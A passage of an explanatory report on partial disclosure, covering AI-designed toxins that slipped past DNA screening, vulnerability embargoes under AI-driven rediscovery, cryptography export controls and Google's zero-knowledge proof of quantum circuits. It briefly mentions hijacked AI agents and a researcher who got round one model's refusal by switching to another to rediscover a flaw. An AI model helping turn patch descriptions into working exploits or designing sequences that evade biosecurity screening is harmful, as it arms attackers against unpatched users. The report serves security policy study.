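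The ban has another gap, this one deliberate. Purely computational research is still legal to fund, even when it includes designing new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The most successful recent example of partial publication in biology came from this kind of research.

### A flaw in DNA screening

Scientists can order DNA by sending its sequence to a company that makes it. Most of these companies screen orders by checking who the customer is and comparing the sequence with those of known toxins and pathogens. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether AI tools for designing proteins could design toxins that the sequence comparison would miss. They used freely available tools to change a toxin's sequence while keeping its predicted shape. The software produced thousands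 of versions, and most of them might have passed the screening, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*.

This work was done on computers, so nobody knew how many of the rewritten toxins would work. James Diggans works at Twist Bioscience, a DNA synthesis company that took part in the repair. He pointed out in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) that researchers can't simply make such proteins to find out whether they are excellent weapons. A later experiment with harmless proteins suggested that current design tools may struggle to change a sequence enough to evade updated screening while keeping the protein working.

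Horvitz and Wittmann wrote an internal report in October 2023 while preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. A small group at the workshop agreed that the problem should be treated like a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers could exploit before its maker has a fix. Microsoft then worked confidentially for ten months with DNA synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. One side kept generating disguised sequences while the other adjusted the screening software to catch them. Companies around the world received the updates, and the team held back public disclosure until the updates were widely adopted, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. The main paper on what Microsoft calls *The Paraphrase Project* appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

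The updated tools caught about 97% of the rewritten sequences that the team considered most likely to work. An attacker could still try ordering a gene in short pieces and joining them later. To test this, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, cut the DNA for 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 fragments, 25 to 200 DNA letters long, and ran them through four screening tools.

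Two of the tools did about as well on fragments as on whole sequences, down to around 50 letters. A third missed many dangerous fragments, and the fourth raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. Wittmann and colleagues used only sequences that at least three of the four tools had already caught whole, which made the test easier. It showed that cutting up a detectable sequence seldom hides it, but not how well the tools detect fragments of sequences they had missed. Detection also fell sharply when a fragment had little in common with the natural version, so better design tools could bring the flaw back.

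Secrecy worked better here than it did for H5N1, mainly because the people who needed the details were few and easy to identify. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium has just over 40 member companies, and repairing a handful of screening tools protects everyone. The repair also existed before the public announcement. With H5N1, the defenders were surveillance laboratories all over the world, and there was no equivalent repair that could make people immune.

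An AI agent is closer to the DNA case when its vendor can retrain it or block an attack centrally, and closer to H5N1 when safety depends on thousands of businesses changing their own settings.

### Access through IBBIS

After the repair, Microsoft still had to decide what to publish. It consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full transparency so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. Diggans noticed that each reviewer's advice matched their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers tended to have the most influence, because the team kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. This is another way over-classification can happen, even when everyone acts in good faith. Diggans wanted the field to agree on categories of information hazard, so that reviewers would have to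 defend their objections in shared terms.

The team eventually published the paper openly and placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva. Microsoft describes the arrangement in some detail:

- **Tiers:** the material ranges from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data and, at the top, working software.
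- **Review:** applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to admit them.
- **Agreements:** successful applicants sign terms suited to the material they want, including a promise not to pass it on.
- **Changes over time:** IBBIS can release material once the risk has subsided, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS can no longer do the job.
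- **Money:** Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently.

*Science* accepted this arrangement in place of its usual requirement to make data available, which Microsoft believes was a first for a leading journal. It provides someone to hold the material, someone to judge the applicants, and money to continue, which is most of what the H5N1 plan lacked. The endowment matters because a restricted archive costs money every year and a research grant eventually runs out, but few startups could afford to provide one.

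Even with a willing host, setting up the tiers took a lot of work. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biosecurity, describes a small international organisation holding a tool and data that closely match the Paraphrase material. NTI doesn't name the organisation, but an IBBIS employee contributed to the report, so it is probably IBBIS. The organisation was still drafting its user agreements when NTI studied it, possibly before the *Science* paper came out. It expected to spend staff time checking every applicant, and it worried about legal fees and about export controls, which had been one of the problems with the H5N1 plan more than a decade earlier.

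NTI also describes an American national laboratory that doesn't share its sensitive model, a detailed simulation of how epidemics would spread through the US population. When a federal agency has a question, the staff run the model and explain the results in briefings. The invented startup plans to handle its attack generator in much the same way. This approach keeps the dangerous part in one place, but the laboratory's computing capacity limits how many questions it can answer, and few journals will publish results from a model that other scientists can't obtain.

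Public information about the IBBIS programme covers its design much better than its results. Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS seems to have published how many people have asked for the data, how many the committee has turned away, or how long applicants wait. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the restricted tier is helping other defenders or is mostly unused. The July 2026 study of fragments again directed readers to IBBIS for its data, so the programme was still open to requests. But that study came largely from the original team, which already had the sequences, so it doesn't show that anyone else has obtained them.

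## What do software vulnerability embargoes show?

The team that repaired DNA screening borrowed the idea of a zero-day from software security, where for decades companies have kept flaws secret while they write fixes. Researchers have measured what vendors and attackers do when that secrecy ends. In 2026 many maintainers began to doubt that the secrecy still works, because several people using AI tools were finding the same flaws at the same time.

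### How an embargo runs

A typical embargo has six steps:

1. A researcher privately reports the flaw to the people who maintain the software, usually with a way to reproduce it, and proposes a publication date.
2. The maintainers confirm the flaw and work out which versions it affects.
3. An authorised organisation assigns a CVE number.
4. The maintainers write and test a fix. If other companies ship the same code, they get time to prepare their own updates.
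5. The maintainers release the fix with an advisory, which lists the affected versions and the update to install.
6. The researcher publishes the technical details, sometimes including code that exploits the flaw.

A CVE number identifies a flaw, but it doesn't mean that anyone has written a fix or agreed to keep the flaw secret. An embargo is a separate agreement among the people who know about the flaw, often made in a few emails. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, the reporting rules for the core of the Linux operating system, lets the kernel's security team hold back a fix for a few days. The team doesn't assign CVE numbers or require them, and it can't sign a non-disclosure agreement because it isn't a formal body.

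The CVE number can also arrive after the fix. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage, now releases some fixes marked "CVE-PENDING" because GitHub takes three to four weeks to assign a number, up from two or three days (Willison, 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*). Users who get neither a number nor an advisory, like those who ran the agents Guan hijacked, may not know there is a fix to install.

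### Four deadlines

The best-known deadlines are hard to compare directly because they start at different points:

| Organisation | The clock starts when | Normal maximum |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | The vendor gets the report | 45 days |
| Google's Project Zero | The vendor gets the report | 90 days, plus up to 30 if a fix arrives in time |
| linux-distros | A researcher posts to the list | 14 days |
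| Linux kernel security team | A fix is ready | 7 days, exceptionally 14 |

CERT/CC normally publishes vulnerabilities after 45 days whether or not the vendor has a patch, though it can move the date in unusual cases. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the vendor releases a fix within that time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix, which gives users time to install it (Google Project Zero, 2019). A fix on day 89 would therefore keep the details private until day 119.

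The linux-distros list is a private mailing list for the security teams of about 20 Linux distributions, which are versions of Linux packaged by organisations such as Debian and Amazon. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* limits embargoes to 14 days and asks for less than seven where possible. The 44 embargoes that began between January and July 2025 lasted 7.2 days on average, though one lasted 20, according to Openwall. Embargoes can be this short because the distributions mostly need time to package and test a fix that somebody else has already written.

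The list also uses a simple form of tiered disclosure. When an embargo ends, the researcher must publish enough detail for outsiders to fix the flaw, but may hold back a working exploit for up to 30 days. Openwall suggests basing the delay on how long someone else would need to write an exploit.

Vendors pay for the fix while their customers bear most of the harm, so a deadline gives vendors a reason to act that they might otherwise lack. As long as a flaw is secret, customers can't complain about the delay or switch to another product. With a fixed publication date, a slow vendor will have to explain itself in public.

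In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it publicly names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). The trial is meant to shorten delays between companies. When a chip maker fixes a driver, a phone maker still has to include the fix in its own update, and the phone's owner is exposed until then. The phone maker can learn from the early notice that a fix is coming and press the chip maker for it. Project Zero kept its 90-day deadline. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of these notices, was still current in November 2026, with new entries for flaws reported to Apple on 30 October.

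### What vendors and attackers do after publication

Arora and Telang's model of the ideal embargo treats disclosure as a way to influence vendors. With Krishnan and Yang, they also measured that influence in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that listed software flaws. They estimated that disclosing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects released patches faster than companies that kept their code private.

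This study was observational, and flaws that become public early may differ from those that stay secret. For example, someone may already be exploiting them, which would hurry the vendor anyway. Project Zero's later records are consistent with the study's finding. Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. They could have sped up for other reasons, but the 90-day deadline doesn't seem to have encouraged them to wait until day 90.

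A deadline helps much less when a project has nobody available to fix the flaw. GNOME (2026), which makes a free desktop for Linux, reports that almost all its maintainers either fix a flaw within one to three weeks or never fix it. Those who never fixed a flaw didn't start as the 90-day deadline approached. Publication sometimes helped anyway, because other contributors could then see the problem and try to fix it.

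Attackers respond to publication too. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang studied this in 2006 with data from honeypots, decoy computers that record attempts to break in. When a vendor patched a flaw that hadn't been public before, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined, because attackers had learned from the patch where to look.

The largest measured effect comes from *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012). Bilge and Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and most hit few machines. After disclosure, the number of attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000.

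The worked comparison of embargoes favoured secrecy much more strongly when it assumed that someone who secretly found a flaw would do only a tenth of the harm of publication. For some of these flaws, the actual share of attacks was far smaller than a tenth. But 100,000 is the top of the range, and counting attacks gives every victim equal weight, even though an attacker with a secret flaw may save it for a few very valuable targets.

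### Spectre and Meltdown

Most embargoes involve one product and one vendor. But in 2017 researchers found two flaws in the design of processors, and nearly every computer maker, operating system developer and cloud company had to help fix them.

Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can work out secrets from those traces by measuring how long the processor takes to fetch different items. The Meltdown attack, which mainly affected Intel chips, let an ordinary program read memory reserved for the operating system. Spectre made other programs leak their own data, and it affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm.

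Jann Horn of Project Zero reported Spectre to the three companies on 1 June 2017 and Meltdown soon afterwards. Other researchers found each flaw independently during the embargo. Chip makers had to write new low-level code, operating system developers had to change how they separated programs from the system's memory, and cloud companies had to restart customers' machines. The companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, more than seven months after the first report and far beyond Project Zero's usual 90 days.

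Linux developers had to do much of their work on the Meltdown repair in public. They based it on KAISER, a defence that researchers at Graz University of Technology had already published for a less serious problem, and from the autumn anyone could watch them adapt it. The change slowed computers down, yet they were adding it unusually quickly and with little explanation. On 26 December an AMD engineer came close to describing Meltdown by proposing to exempt AMD's chips because they didn't let speculative memory references reach data belonging to a more privileged part of the system.

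Bloggers and journalists put the clues together over the New Year. *The Register* reported on 2 January that Intel chips had a serious design flaw, and the next day a researcher in Amsterdam showed that he could read protected memory. The companies published that day, six days early.

Some important defenders had heard nothing until then. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed the US government's cybersecurity centre before the news broke. CERT/CC, which exists to coordinate this kind of disclosure, also learned of the flaws from the public announcement. It first advised replacing the processor, but soon withdrew that advice. The developers of FreeBSD, another operating system, heard only in late December. Many smaller cloud companies had no warning, although their larger competitors had been preparing for months.

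The long embargo gave the largest companies time to protect many people. Microsoft, Apple, Google and the main cloud providers had fixes finished or nearly finished on the day of publication. But the extra months didn't guarantee good fixes. On 22 January Intel asked customers to stop installing its first Spectre update because it was making some computers restart unexpectedly. Nobody has shown that attackers used either flaw before publication, though such attacks leave few traces.

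A shorter deadline would probably not have solved the problem either. In *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* (2023), Solar Designer, who runs the linux-distros list, accepted that 14 days may be too short for processor flaws. He was glad that researchers had brought almost none of them to the list, and called this luck. The companies' choice of recipients was harder to excuse. They told the vendors who could write a fix but left out organisations that could have prepared everyone else for it.

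### A secret that lasted a week

In late April 2026 a security team published Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that an AI scan had found in about an hour, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. The flaw let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. Hyunwoo Kim looked for similar flaws and found a pair now called Dirty Frag. He contacted the kernel's security team on 30 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*. Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported one of the two flaws nine hours after Kim did (jefftk, 2026, *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*).

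The embargo was due to end on 12 May. On 5 May kernel developers added a fix for that flaw to a public code repository without drawing attention to its importance. This is common practice for Linux, and Openwall's rules make an exception for it, although a public fix normally ends the secrecy. A researcher then said publicly that the change resembled Copy Fail. A programmer who goes by SiCk read the change, built a working attack and published it on 7 May. SiCk (2026) explains in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that this required no leak, since SiCk had never been in contact with anyone inside the embargo.

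The linux-distros maintainers asked Kim to publish his full account that day, five days early. InfoQ (2026) reported that neither flaw had a CVE number and that users had no finished patches to install. As with Meltdown, developers had published a repair for a secret flaw and hoped that nobody would understand it. Outsiders took about two months to understand the Meltdown repair in 2017, and two days to understand this one in 2026.

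SiCk doesn't mention using AI, so the speed could reflect how many people were looking for another Copy Fail. But AI makes fixes easier to recognise. Jefftk gave the code change to three AI models with its public description, and all three identified it as a security patch. Without the description, one rated this certain, one probable and one unlikely. He ran each test only once and included no harmless changes for comparison, so he doesn't claim to have measured how often models get this right.

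Maintainers were also getting reports of other flaws from several people at once. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, describes the kernel's security team receiving up to three reports of one issue within two days. Willison quotes Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer, as saying that duplicates were arriving daily on the team's private list, which had never happened before. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a public security mailing list, Lang (2026) reported that Red Hat was getting duplicates from independent groups using AI while embargoes were still running.

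None of these reports gives a rate comparable to the 2017 estimates of rediscovery. They come from popular projects that many people scan with similar tools, where overlap should be highest. ROI AI (2026), a company that had reported a dozen flaws to the cloud software project OpenStack, said that nobody had called any of them a duplicate and thought that maintainers were exaggerating the problem. Still, duplicates are frequent enough that maintainers can no longer assume a flaw reported today will stay secret for 90 days.

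### Ten minutes after the fix

In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, described a flaw in an OCaml library for web servers that could let a visitor read files outside the site's shared folder. Researchers reported it privately on 11 August, developers posted a fix for public review on 14 August, and the repaired version came out on 20 August, according to CIRCL's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026). The CVE record followed on 29 August, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026).

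Madhavapeddy would once have thought a week or two between the fix and the release was reasonable. This time, about ten minutes after the fix appeared, his website began receiving requests that tried the same kind of trick. He concluded that automated systems were watching public code repositories. Attackers constantly send requests like these to websites at random, so some might have come anyway. He doesn't report a successful break-in.

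His second observation, that his own AI agents found the flaw from a rough description, is more worrying for anyone who plans to publish part of a finding. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes him saying that he "could have been exploiting it well before the public patch was available". Claude Fable refused the task, but Madhavapeddy could switch to DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one model's safeguards did not protect the secret. This was a single flaw of a familiar type, and he already knew that there was something to find, but an attacker who reads a public notice would know that too.

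In other 2026 cases, the time from patch to exploit was also hours or days. The Decoder reports that a researcher named Anand compared the code of React, a popular tool for building websites, before and after a set of security patches. With a language model's help, he had a working exploit in 30 minutes, which used to take experienced specialists days.

AI agents have sped up a trend that began before they could do this work. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, calculated that the average time between a patch and the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Those averages include only the small minority of flaws that attackers exploited. Half an hour is still much harder to deal with than five days, because few organisations can test and install an update that quickly. Such fast exploitation also weakens the case for Project Zero's extra 30 days, because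 withholding technical details after a fix is out protects users only if attackers can't work them out from the fix.

### The case for shorter embargoes

Tarreau (2026) argues in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that "embargoes now play against security", because users stay exposed while maintainers wait, and anyone could find the same flaw in the meantime. He now removes unnecessary details from the description of a fix, adds the fix to the code and releases a new version immediately. He also thinks attackers don't need the best models, since a determined person can run a small one several times.

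The formulas from the earlier comparison of embargoes support his position on long embargoes. If a flaw stays secret for a week on average and everyone needs a week to install a fix, a seven-day embargo reduces average exposure unless outsiders run more than 63% of the affected systems. That limit falls to 36% for a 14-day embargo, 16% for 30 days and 5% for 90 days. The one-week average for secrecy is a guess, and it counts every rediscovery as an attacker's. Most known duplicates come from people who reported the flaw, so the true limits are probably higher. Even so, the last 60 days of a 90-day embargo would protect hardly anyone, because an attacker would almost certainly have the flaw by then.

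Several projects changed or reconsidered their rules in 2026:

- The Linux kernel now tells researchers to treat any flaw they found with AI as already public, because such flaws often reach the security team from several people on the same day. They should report it openly but keep back the reproducer, the input or code that triggers it, and send that privately if a maintainer asks.
- GNOME cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from 1 August. It applies the same limit to all reports, since most now involve AI and reporters seldom admit using it.
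- The maintainers of Wasmtime, which runs programs compiled to a portable format called WebAssembly, discussed ending their practice of announcing a security release three days ahead. One feared that the announcement would prompt people to find the flaw with a language model. In Schneidereit (2026), in *Should we rethink our disclosure policy?*, the alternative is a private list for organisations that rely on the software, which would have to renew their places regularly so that the list didn't keep growing.

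Coopersmith (2026) pointed to similar discussions among the makers of the servers that look up internet addresses. Governments have been slower to abandon the older approach. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that in July 2026 US, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies jointly published guidance on running a coordinated disclosure programme.

Project Zero's early notices seem to conflict with Wasmtime's worries, but the two cases differ in how much a reader could learn from a notice. An AI agent that knows Apple has an unspecified flaw in a large set of image-handling code still has a lot to search, while a notice that a small program will get a security fix on Thursday narrows the search considerably. The startup with the leaking support agents must also choose how much to reveal in its public warning.

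### Why maintainers can't simply patch faster

A shorter deadline gives less time to maintainers who already have too many reports. Craig-Wood received about 20 security reports in rclone's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three-quarters of them contained something that needed attention. According to Willison (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used file-transfer program curl, was spending hours a day on reports in April, and many of them were very good. The kernel's security team had to bring in more maintainers.

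GNOME considered publishing every vulnerability report immediately but decided this would be unkind to maintainers, who might feel pressured to fix flaws urgently. GNOME also lacks people to run any disclosure policy. The developer who tracks its deadlines, with support from Red Hat, announced that he would stop taking new reports in November, and nobody had yet agreed to replace him.

Hurried repairs also introduce new flaws. The fix for Dirty Frag accidentally made another Linux flaw exploitable for about nine days, according to a message from Kim quoted in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (Schaumann, 2026). More testing might have caught the problem, but the developers would have had to test while attackers were already studying their first fix.

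In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for OpenStack, sees overwork as a reason to keep fewer reports secret. Handling so many in private has led to accidental early disclosures, and developers also paste secret reports into public AI services to help them write fixes. If he published the reports at once, a much larger group could help. His colleagues replied that some AI companies promise not to train on customers' text, that new material takes about six months to reach a public model, and that finding a flaw with AI still takes time and money. Stanley decided to keep the 90-day maximum for embargoes but to urge colleagues to avoid them unless they need one.

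Immediate publication could also discourage some people from reporting flaws. ROI AI complained that OpenStack had made one of its serious findings public and said it wouldn't have reported the flaw if it had known this would happen. That is one company's complaint, but a researcher who doesn't trust a maintainer to keep a finding secret can sell it or leave it unreported.

Faster patching also wouldn't protect users who don't install the patch. Schneier (2026) wrote in September that AI was helping defenders more than attackers overall, because companies were repairing record numbers of flaws. But he added that users now had to install updates immediately. A cloud company can update its own servers within hours, but a hospital may need weeks to check that an update won't stop its equipment working. An embargo can't help the hospital unless it is one of the organizations told about the flaw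 early.

The kernel's new rule treats the flaw as public and withholds only the reproducer, the code that triggers it. This lets everyone work on the fix without giving a ready-made attack to people who couldn't build one themselves. Madhavapeddy's experiment suggests that there are fewer and fewer such people, since an AI agent may be able to turn a public description into a working attack before most users have installed the fix.

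## What did controls on cryptography achieve?

Linux developers decide for themselves what to hold back. In cryptography, the US government spent decades trying to decide for everyone. It used three kinds of control that people often confuse:

| Control | What it restricted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy orders and review before publication | A researcher's unpublished idea | George Davida's patent application, 1978 |
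| Export licences for products | Sales of finished software and equipment abroad | Web browsers with 40-bit keys |
| Export rules applied to published code | Posting source code where foreigners could read it | *Bernstein v. United States* |

Of these controls, review before publication is the most like tiered disclosure, because both determine who learns about a finding and when. Export licences control who can buy a product, even if everyone already knows how it works.

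### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

Under a 1951 law, the US Patent Office can order inventors to keep an application secret if a defence agency believes publication would harm national security. Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device. In April 1978 the office issued him a secrecy order at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. He could have gone to prison for discussing his invention. His chancellor protested, the press took up the case, and the office lifted the order in June.

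The order reached Davida only because he had applied for a patent. Two years earlier, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had simply published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. Some orders also came too late. In early 1987 the Patent Office ordered Adi Shamir and two colleagues in Israel to keep secret a way to prove one's identity with zero-knowledge proofs, the tool Google used in 2026 to withhold a finding. They had already presented the work at conferences, and the office soon withdrew the order.

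The NSA wanted to see papers before journals printed them. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended a voluntary scheme in which researchers would send their papers to the NSA but could refuse any changes it asked for. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing against any restraint on research outside government.

In 1989 Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer at Xerox, wrote a paper on fast encryption for ordinary computers. Xerox submitted it to the NSA, which asked the company not to publish. Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed. But a reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties campaigner, who posted it to an internet discussion group. Merkle presented the work at a conference the following year. Shamir and Eli Biham later broke a 16-round version of Khafre, one of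 the ciphers in the paper. Anyone considering Khafre needed to know about that weakness, and outsiders could hardly have found it without seeing the cipher.

A powerful code-breaking technique called differential cryptanalysis was kept secret for 16 years. IBM engineers knew of it by 1974, when they were designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's standard cipher. They kept it quiet at the NSA's request, and nobody published it until Biham and Shamir did in 1990. The secret probably lasted longer because few people outside government were studying ciphers for much of that time. IBM had strengthened DES against the technique, but designers elsewhere spent those years building ciphers that it could break.

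### Weak encryption for export

Until 1996 the US government classed most encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a licence to sell them abroad. From 1992 mass-market software could get quick approval if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles the number. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days to find the key to a message encrypted with the export version. He used the idle time of about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

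The export edition of Lotus Notes, an office program, used 64-bit keys from 1996 but gave the NSA a way to read 24 of the bits, so the NSA had to guess only 40 bits while everyone else had to guess all 64. This was tiered access built into a product. When the press reported it in 1997, it embarrassed Swedish officials who had been using the program.

The government relaxed the rules in stages. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain keys. It dropped that condition in 1998. The same year, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit DES key in less than three days. From January 2000 companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a one-time review.

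### When code counts as speech

To apply export rules to published code, regulators had to decide whether it counted as a publication or a product. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* but ruled that a floppy disk containing the same source code was a munition. In 1997 supporters of the encryption program PGP used this distinction to export its code as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into a computer.

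Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle. It turned a hash function, which Americans could export freely, into a cipher. The department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that it restricted speech before it was published. An appeal panel agreed, two to one, in 1999.

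The case never produced a final precedent. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and in January 2000 the government began allowing people to post source code publicly if they notified the government. A judge dismissed what was left of the lawsuit in 2003. In a similar case in 2000, another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code. These rulings limit what the US government can forbid, but they don't prevent a researcher from choosing to withhold code or a vendor from requiring a researcher to withhold it under a contract.

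### Did the controls slow adoption abroad?

Officials admitted that foreigners could get strong encryption if they tried, but argued that most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. American companies made most of the world's browsers and operating systems, so a weak default would leave a lot of foreign traffic readable even if better products were available.

There is some evidence that the controls had an effect. Foreign customers received 40-bit browsers by default. When the security consultant Eric Murray tested about 8,000 secure web servers in 2000, he rated 32% as dangerously weak. In 1996, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, recommended relaxing the controls gradually instead of abolishing them. But it also concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm overall.

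Foreign suppliers offered the strong encryption that American companies could not freely export, which is evidence against the controls' effectiveness. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. An Australian programmer wrote Fortify, a free program that upgraded the export version of Netscape's browser to 128-bit encryption. Two other programmers in Australia wrote SSLeay, which developed into OpenSSL, the encryption software that much of the web came to rely on.

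The number of products doesn't show how many people used them, though, and figures on how much foreign traffic the NSA could read are secret. Patents, the cost of certificates and slow computers, among other things, also slowed the spread of encryption. Even after the controls had gone, it took until about 2017 for half of web pages to load over encrypted connections. The controls probably weakened the encryption that ordinary people abroad used in the 1990s, but they are much less likely to have stopped a foreign government or a careful criminal from using something better.

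### Ciphers that outlived the rules

Web servers still had to communicate with export browsers, so programmers built the weak ciphers into server software. Many servers accepted them long after 2000. In March 2015 researchers in France, Spain and elsewhere published an attack called FREAK that exploited this.

In FREAK, an attacker between a browser and a website alters the browser's opening message so that it asks for export-grade encryption. The server replies with a weak 512-bit key. The browser should reject this key because it never asked for one, but a bug made several popular browsers accept it. The attacker can then work out the private half of the key in about seven hours, using roughly $100 of rented computing. Many servers reused the same weak key until someone restarted them, so one calculation could expose many visitors. More than a third of servers with trusted certificates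 accepted export-grade keys when the attack became public.

Logjam, published two months later, was a similar attack on a different method of agreeing keys. It exploited a flaw in the protocol, so even a browser without bugs could be vulnerable. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number to agree keys. After a week of preparatory work on that number, the researchers could break each connection that used it in about a minute.

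A US government rule meant to weaken only foreign encryption left American websites exposed 15 years after it ended, though the browser bug and years of neglect also contributed. Withholding a research paper leaves nothing like this in other people's software. A vendor would run the same kind of risk, however, if it shipped an AI agent with a less protected mode for vetted researchers and then forgot to remove that mode.

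### Google withholds its circuits

In 2026 Google tried to publish a result about breaking elliptic-curve cryptography without publishing the method. This cryptography protects web traffic, software updates and the signatures that authorise Bitcoin payments. Each user has a public key and a private key, and no ordinary computer can work out the private key from the public one in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could do so with Shor's algorithm. Nobody has built a quantum computer that large, but estimates of the necessary size help organisations decide how soon to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that quantum computers aren't known to solve quickly.

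Google announced its finding on 31 March. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reported two new quantum circuits, or sequences of elementary operations, for breaking a 256-bit curve. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer, and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine running time. The other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Babbush and colleagues estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run either circuit, about a twentieth of the previous estimate. If the machine had done half the calculation in advance, it could find a private key in about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment before it is recorded.

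Google's researchers had previously published circuits like these in full. This time they thought that the details might help an attacker, but that saying nothing would mislead people about how much time they had. An estimate without evidence could also do damage, because the value of a cryptocurrency depends on public confidence. So they published the estimates with a zero-knowledge proof.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The security company Trail of Bits gives a simple example in Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*. Suppose a program adds two private numbers and outputs 5. The proof assures everyone that the program ran correctly and produced 5, but nobody can tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In Google's proof, the private input was the circuit, and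 the program was a checker that worked like this:

1. It computed a digital fingerprint of the circuit, so that Google couldn't later claim to have meant a different one.
2. It used the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 random test inputs, so that Google couldn't pick easy ones.
3. It simulated the circuit on each input and stopped if an answer was wrong.
4. It counted the qubits and operations and published upper limits for them.

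The proof covers point addition, the step that takes up most of Shor's algorithm. Google calculated the resources needed for the full attack from this step. The nine-minute figure also depends on assumptions about hardware that doesn't exist yet. The proof revealed two general features of the design, but earlier work had used both, so this gave away little.

Partial publication should have suited this finding well, because a bank replacing its encryption needs to know roughly how large a quantum computer would have to be to break its current encryption, but doesn't need the circuit. With the H5N1 papers, surveillance laboratories and potential attackers would have wanted the same mutations. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) urged other research teams to publish only part of such findings too. They had consulted the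 US government, though it's unclear whether officials received the circuits, and they gave no date for releasing them.

### A forged proof

Two weeks later, Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits used two bugs in Google's proof-checking software to forge a proof that appeared to beat Google's own. It described a circuit with 1,164 qubits, slightly fewer than Google's best, and no Toffoli gates. The software accepted the proof, although no such circuit could exist.

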